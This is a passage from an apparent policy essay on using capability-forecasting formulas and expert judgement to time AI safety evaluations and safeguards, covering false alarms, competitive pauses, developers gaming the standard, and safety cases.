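A developer following this standard will have many false alarms. At a probability of exactly 2 percent, 49 out of 50 early evaluations will find nothing. This is intended, because missing one threshold is as bad as running 50 evaluations. But the false alarms could do more harm than this comparison assumes if staff stop taking alarms seriously after the first 20. Making early evaluations routine would help, since a routine test that finds nothing doesn't feel like a mistake. The results can also improve the law.

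Anthropic raises the more serious concern that if one developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose some of its ability to do safety research. In the cost-loss rule, this raises C, the cost of the precaution, which justifies requiring more evidence before a pause. The concern hardly applies to evaluations or early work on safeguards, which don't require anyone to stop.

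Another objection is that developers could game the standard. A company in a hurry has an incentive to search for a law that puts the threshold far away, but under the one-way rule such a law doesn't help it until the law has passed the strictest tests. The company could still set a late default date or a low value for the loss, so someone outside the team whose model is being assessed should set both and publish them before the forecast. People who want AI development to slow down could also search for an alarming formula, which is another reason to fix the list in advance.

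The documentation could go into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, and acknowledges that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because AI systems develop new abilities as they advance. Forecasts face the same difficulty, which is a reason to treat a long record of success with some caution.

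The hardest objection to a strict standard for formulas is that it may leave decisions to something worse. If a developer can't use a law, it will probably ask experts, and their recent record is poor. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters (people chosen for their past accuracy) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Even Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

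Formulas haven't clearly done better. The two forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues missed by about 6 and 20 points, but these errors can't be fairly compared with Todd's error of 62 points because they concerned a different benchmark over a shorter period. The trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss up to the end of 2025 would also have given forecasts that were much too slow. Todd's results are weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because the forecasts all cover one period, and a single acceleration could have made most of them wrong together. Experts might be too optimistic in the next period.

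The record supports using formulas and experts together when deciding whether to bring a precaution forward. If experts expect a threshold in 2030 and a law that passes the basic checks gives a reasonable chance of 2028, the developer should start the cheap preparations in time for 2028. For delays, expert judgement should meet the same evidence requirements as a law, as far as they apply. An expert can register a forecast, give a range of dates and state what would change it, and an outside body can score the results. An expert who wants a safeguard postponed should also need nine correct forecasts in a row, and Todd's evidence suggests that few people have such a record.
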